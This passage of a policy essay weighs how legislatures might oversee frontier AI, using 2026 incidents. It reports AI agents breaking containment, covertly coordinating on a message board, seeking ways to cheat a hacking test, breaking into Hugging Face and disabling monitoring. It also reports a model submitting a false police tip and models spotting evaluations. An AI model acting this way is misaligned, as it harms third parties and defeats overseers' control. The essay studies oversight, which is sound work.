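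Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to remove passages from the review or to veto it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

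Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt greatly reduces the value of a clean result. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that the company's tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous models, a clean result cuts the chance of danger to about 1 per cent. If they catch only 10 per cent, it cuts the chance to about 9 per cent.

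Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some reasons the tests might miss something. Models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the company builds larger models.

Examples in the internal report, which the public could not read, also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring and would have had no way of knowing it.

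Anthropic had engaged these reviewers before it agreed to give METR much better access. It announced that, from 15 October, six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team and would be given company computers and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis but kept the right to remove non-public information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used its right to remove material to take out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help its competitors. METR could still disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it.

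METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets this threshold itself and had revised it since its previous risk report, without needing approval from any public official.

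Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them, by METR's own account, have close social ties to people at AI companies. The point about authority is correct, since a bank cannot remove its supervisor for writing an unwelcome report. But METR has published unwelcome conclusions, so the arrangement has given outsiders information they would not otherwise have had.

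Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Even an inspector with full legal authority would face this difficulty. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence, so that researchers can work out what a good safety standard would be before anyone tries to audit against one.

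The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) puts more of the blame on who does the testing, arguing that safety claims about AI still rely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. This slightly understates the role of the British institute, a public body, but even the institute can test only the models that companies agree to show it.

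### The reported request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects the US government's own, has far more technical expertise than the civilian testing centres. Yet in 2026 it appears to have learned of an important advance in code-breaking from AI companies.

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages because nobody knows how to solve the underlying mathematical problems fast enough. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that Anthropic researchers had found with an AI model. One badly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

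Later findings were more sensitive. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), the agencies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". The two descriptions may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but outsiders had no technical details to check them against.

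The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

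OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not name any affected algorithm. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

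The companies did not confirm the request or announce a pause. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they also argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, privately told the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause, partly because it feared China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

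On 8 December the NSA disputed reports by two news organizations that it had asked for a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies have not discussed any such request. The disclosures are much better established, because both the companies and the government have confirmed them. The NSA has its own mathematicians and was probably well able to judge the findings once it had them, but it had no way to know about them before the companies chose to tell it.

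VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He does not name the models, give the reasons or cite any law that authorized the decisions. If he is right, American officials have already stopped some releases, although neither Congress nor California's legislature has passed a frontier AI law that gives officials that power. A company that objected would have no published decision to challenge in court, and members of Congress would have no record to ask about at a hearing.

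## What the delegation models imply for AI oversight

Political scientists built the delegation models around agencies such as the EPA, so applying them to AI is mostly inference. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 allow a rough test of some of the models' results.

### Uncertainty is not enough

In the basic model, uncertainty favours delegation, and few legislators can guess what AI models will be able to do in two years. But the gain from delegating depends on how much of that uncertainty the agency can remove. If the agency's aims are at a distance d from the legislature's, delegation helps only if the agency removes more than d² of the variance.

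Suppose the variance is 9, and an agency at a distance of 2 removes 5 of it. Delegating adds 4 to the legislature's loss through drift (the distance squared) but removes 5 of variance, so the loss falls from 9 to 8. Now suppose the technology becomes so unpredictable that the variance rises to 30, while the agency can remove only 3. Delegating then raises the loss from 30 to 31, so the legislature has less reason to delegate even though it is far more uncertain.

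A public body probably passes this test on some subjects and not others. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how well models can hack, and OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's results when explaining how OpenAI's own models had broken into another company. On that subject, the institute clearly knows more than Parliament. It is much less clear that anyone in government can tell whether a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend.

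Companies know more about their models than any public body does, which is the best argument for laws like California's SB 53 that leave most of the content of safety policy to the companies. In the delegation model's terms, such laws delegate to a well-informed agent whose aims may differ greatly from the public's. The companies also know less than they appear to. In 2026, OpenAI took weeks to realize that its AI agents were breaking out of the systems meant to contain them.

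### Foreseeing, understanding and acting

Spence drew mainly on environmental and energy policy to argue that politicians often cannot foresee, understand or act on technical choices. SB 53 can be used to test whether each of these claims holds for AI.

California's legislators foresaw that a developer might lose control of a model, but they made this reportable only if it caused death or injury. An analysis by the California Assembly put the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Ten months after the governor signed the law, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and nobody was hurt. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. As Spence would expect, the legislators had foreseen the danger but not the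 form it would take.

Numerical thresholds have a similar problem. Suppose the number of training operations needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, which is below both the American and the European thresholds. Meanwhile, if companies keep buying more chips, ordinary models will exceed the thresholds. A fixed number would then cover some developers who pose little danger and miss some who pose a lot. Europe's legislators let the Commission change the number, while California's kept that decision for themselves, with advice from a state department. If Spence is right about how rarely legislatures act, the European arrangement should work better over time.

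The attack on Hugging Face exposed another weakness in these thresholds, which count only the operations used in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to AI agents that used "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort" on their tasks. The agents also pooled their work on an improvised message board, which made them far more capable than any one of them alone. A count of training operations measures neither the reasoning effort nor the collaboration. Raising or lowering the thresholds would not fix this, but letting an agency choose a different measure might.

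The premise that politicians do not understand the technology they oversee is weaker for AI. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how he, as the sponsor of SB 53, drew on recommendations from an expert working group that the governor had convened. Also, nobody needed to understand neural networks to see that one company's software had broken into another company.

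The evidence about why that happened is harder to judge. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, study the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked through about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had thought and done. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". A legislative committee would have little hope of checking conclusions that specialists had this much trouble reaching.

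The evidence on whether legislators act is mixed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the veto a mistake. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 was also weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. However, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier AI laws. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Legislatures can therefore act on AI, but so far these states have mostly chosen measures that do not require them to decide how safe a model should be.

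After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Lupia and McCubbins thought legislators could learn from credible outsiders, and a company that asks for stricter regulation of itself is usually one. But legislators can learn less from this request than it appears, because a large company may also want rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

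### What happens if the regulator does nothing

Under the EU AI Act, a model stays on the market unless the Commission restricts or withdraws it. A law could instead ban every new model until a regulator approved it, as American law does with drugs. In Stephenson's model of enactment costs, officials would then have to do the paperwork for approving a model rather than for withdrawing one.

The effect on how much officials investigate depends on what they would do if they learned nothing. The table reuses the numbers from the worked example of Stephenson's model. Officials expect the choice they lean towards to be 0.4 better than the alternative, and acting reduces their payoff by either 0 or 0.2.

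| What officials believe at first | What they must do paperwork for | Chance of learning the truth if acting is free | Chance if acting costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is probably safe | Withdrawing it | 18% | 8% |
| The model is probably safe | Approving it | 18% | 32% |
| The model is probably dangerous | Withdrawing it | 18% | 32% |
| The model is probably dangerous | Approving it | 18% | 8% |

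Officials will presumably think that most new models are safe enough to sell. If they can only withdraw models, making withdrawal harder gives them less reason to look for danger, because finding it would commit them to a long fight. If they have to approve models, they expect to do the paperwork anyway, and finding a danger would spare them from it. With the same beliefs and the same paperwork, they learn the truth four times as often under the approval rule.

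The result reverses for officials who initially think an AI model is dangerous. Under an approval rule, they would refuse it without further study, and making approval harder would give them even less reason to find out whether they were wrong.

An approval rule does not by itself encourage investigation. When acting takes no work, the officials in the table learn the truth 18 per cent of the time under either rule. The effect also shrinks if they have to justify refusals as thoroughly as approvals. A legislature that wants well-informed decisions about AI should therefore focus more on which decision takes the most work than on whether to call its system licensing. In Europe, the model implies that long litigation over withdrawals would discourage the AI Office from investigating AI models it thinks are probably safe.

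Approval rules may still improve the evidence by making the company do the research. If Tai's theory carries over to AI, a sceptical regulator that controlled access to the market could demand better safety tests than a legislature would. However, the regulator would need to be able to recognize a good test.

Stephenson's model fits less well when a regulator has no power to act. In the model, an agency that cannot adopt a rule has no reason to research it, yet the British institute investigates AI systems that it cannot restrict. Its findings are still useful because ministers can take its advice and developers can fix the problems it finds. Stephenson's model leaves out these reasons to investigate, so it probably understates how much a purely advisory body will learn.

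The lack of reliable tests is a bigger problem. Stephenson assumes that an agency can always improve its chance of learning the truth by spending more. But Anthropic declined to report the full results of one set of tests in its documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The tests put the model in staged situations where it could do extreme things, such as attempt a murder. The model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation.

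Suppose the best available methods reveal the truth at most 10 per cent of the time. Officials in the table who would otherwise have learned it 18 or 32 per cent of the time now learn it only 10 per cent of the time. Extra paperwork cannot raise that rate, but it can still lower it to 8 per cent. While tests are this poor, there is little reason to use such hurdles to encourage research, but there is still reason not to obstruct a regulator that finds something.

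An agency in Stephenson's model also knows when its research has failed. But a regulator testing an AI system may get a reassuring result and believe it when the system has detected the test. Paying for better tests may therefore be more useful than changing the rules for using them, especially since a good method would help with every later system. Stephenson's model leaves out that benefit because it covers only a single decision.

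### Who raised the alarm in 2026

Public oversight of AI could rely on complaints from outsiders, which McCubbins and Schwartz called "fire alarms". They thought legislators would usually prefer these to "police patrols". This works only if someone notices the harm, knows who caused it and tells an official who can respond.

| | Attack on Hugging Face | False tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
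| First warning or event | Late May: an OpenAI team saw unauthorized internet use | 18 July: the model sent the tip |
| First to recognize the harm | Hugging Face, within about five days of the break-in | Anthropic, after 72 days |
| Developer learned of its role | 20 July | 28 September |
| First to tell officials | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Anthropic, on 7 October |
| Public learned of the developer's role | 21 July | 9 October |

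In May, AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately started leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages. One team saw some of the agents' activity in late May, including internet access that the company had not allowed. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the store. The leaders who handled the crash did not know that the agents had used the store as a message board, or what the messages meant. Staff repaired the store, and OpenAI resumed its tests.

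AI agents taking a difficult hacking test had set up a new message board by 8 July. They were looking for ways to cheat, and on 11 July some of them broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and warned the public on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible.

OpenAI's own security alert about its internal systems came on 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company discovered its role the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

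Fire-alarm oversight partly worked in this case. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack quickly and told the authorities. But it is an AI company with its own security team, and it used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. A hospital or a small business might have noticed nothing. Even Hugging Face could not identify the attacker until OpenAI contacted it.

OpenAI's early warning and the FAA's knowledge of the 737 MAX both failed to help because the information did not reach the group that needed it. A law punishing companies for hiding information would not have helped much, since the people handling the July crash had nothing to hide.

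No one complained in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no homicide detective received it.

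Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, told the police nine days later and also notified the White House. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Detection took 72 of the 81 days. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Anthropic would therefore have met the deadline even if the law had covered the false tip.

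The false tip did little harm, but it is the worse result for fire-alarm oversight, because the spam filter that protected the detectives also left nobody with a reason to complain. Other small errors, spread over many websites, could go unnoticed in the same way, and only the developer would have the records to find them.

Patrols by the developer can detect problems. In July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed its records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Officials would need access to the same records to run such patrols themselves.

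Employees can also raise an alarm. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. At least part of the problem at OpenAI was that people who saw the warning signs did not realize how serious they were, and legal protection does not solve that.

### California's suit and the price of candour

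Officials used older laws to respond to the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November, nearly four months after OpenAI admitted its role, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI endangered people by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which would make it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The nonprofit group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology had already sued OpenAI over the attack.

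Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

Part of Bonta's case comes from what OpenAI published about itself, including its discovery that AI agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. This is how fire-alarm oversight should work, with an official acting on public information. But using companies' disclosures against them also gives them a reason to publish less, or to avoid looking for problems they would have to explain.

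Wijk and colleagues felt a similar pressure, although they took no payment for their investigation. They write that they were aware their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also limited the dates they could study to 26 June to 13 July, and its handling of the incident was outside their remit. They therefore could not investigate why the warning in May had so little effect.

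### An AI agency, or the agencies that already exist

In a 2016 article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a specialized agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The makers of certified systems would have more limited liability.

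Scherer's plan addresses the legislature's lack of expertise, and it gives companies a reason to bring evidence to the agency without the plan having to ban anything. Its main weakness is that the value of a certificate depends on the quality of the agency's tests. If the agency certified a dangerous model after a poor test, the developer would face less liability and have less reason to be careful. In the basic delegation model, such an agency adds drift without removing much uncertainty.

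Others object that existing agencies are enough. Drug and aviation regulators know more about medicine and aircraft than an AI agency would. The California Attorney General's office has told AI companies that they must comply with existing state laws, and Bonta's suit is an attempt to enforce one.

This argument is good when applied to AI used in hospitals or cars, where most of the relevant knowledge concerns medicine or road safety. It is less convincing for what happens inside an AI company. No sector regulator was responsible for watching OpenAI's hacking tests, and the public nuisance suit came only after the damage. A small AI agency that dealt with the models themselves, and left their uses to existing regulators, would avoid most of the duplication.

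### Licensing before release or before training

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before training or releasing an advanced model. This would shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer and let officials act before people are using the model.

Requiring a licence to release a model would probably not have prevented either of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI says the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on the market, and the false tip came from how Anthropic was using it. Requiring a licence to train models would have covered OpenAI's prototype, but the regulator would have had to judge the model before it existed.

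Licensing could still be worthwhile for other dangers, such as criminals misusing a model after its release. The designers of a licensing scheme would need to decide whether to regulate products or laboratories. For laboratories, rules about isolating and monitoring models during tests seem more useful than a single decision about release, because officials can check a network connection more easily than a model's aims.

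### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a way round the public sector's low pay and slow procedures. Governments would license private companies to act as regulators and require AI developers to buy regulation from one of them. Governments would set the outcomes they wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Each private regulator would work out how to achieve those outcomes and would lose its licence if it failed.

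Private regulators could pay enough to hire AI experts and could compete to develop better methods. But developers would prefer lenient regulators, so the government would have to recognize leniency and punish it. This is feasible for common accidents, but for rare catastrophes the results come too slowly. Suppose one regulator allows a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year and another allows 0.1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90 per cent under the first and 99 per cent under the second, so a government that judged them by outcomes would usually see no difference.

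To tell the regulators apart, officials would have to examine their methods, which takes much of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark's proposal was meant to make unnecessary. The proposal therefore looks better suited to everyday harms than to the dangers that most worry people about frontier models.

### Mandatory disclosure

Disclosure rules address hidden information directly. Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents, with deep access to the developer's evidence. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

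A legal duty would have some advantages over the current reliance on goodwill. Investigators would worry less about whether a company would invite them back, and an honest company would be less likely to be sued while a secretive rival escaped.

The strongest objection is that a company cannot report what it has not discovered. If reporting brings lawsuits and bad publicity, a duty that begins at discovery gives companies a reason not to look. A better rule would also require developers to monitor their AI agents and keep the records, so that failing to look would itself be a violation. It would cover near misses too, because a rule limited to deaths and injuries would have missed the Hugging Face attack, as SB 53 did.

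Oversight also depends on who can read the reports. SB 53 incident reports go to the legislature and the governor but not to members of the public who request them, and the state may redact what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Outside experts are the people most likely to notice what a report leaves out, so withholding the details from them leaves legislators to judge the reports with whatever expertise they have.

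### AI tools for legislators

Legislators could also use AI to understand technical subjects themselves. This addresses Spence's second premise. If it worked, it would weaken the usual case for delegation, because a principal that can observe the shock does not need an expert. An AI system could compare a company's safety framework with its incident reports, or explain to a committee member why two cost estimates differ.

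The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence that such tools can help. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the intrusion in hours, and estimated that this would usually have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A legislature that relied on commercial models could face the same obstacle when investigating a serious incident.

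A legislature that used AI systems to oversee AI companies would also be relying on those companies, since they make many of the best models. A legislator with no other source of expertise could not easily tell whether an AI system's summary had left out something important. Wijk and colleagues could at least check samples of their AI agents' work against the original records, but this took skills that most legislative staff do not have. Using models from competing developers would reduce this risk, unless they all made the same mistakes.

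AI tools would make technical choices easier to understand, which would help legislators who already want to examine them. But legislators who don't expect the subject to win them votes would still have little reason to ask. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment even though the office gave it its own source of technical advice.
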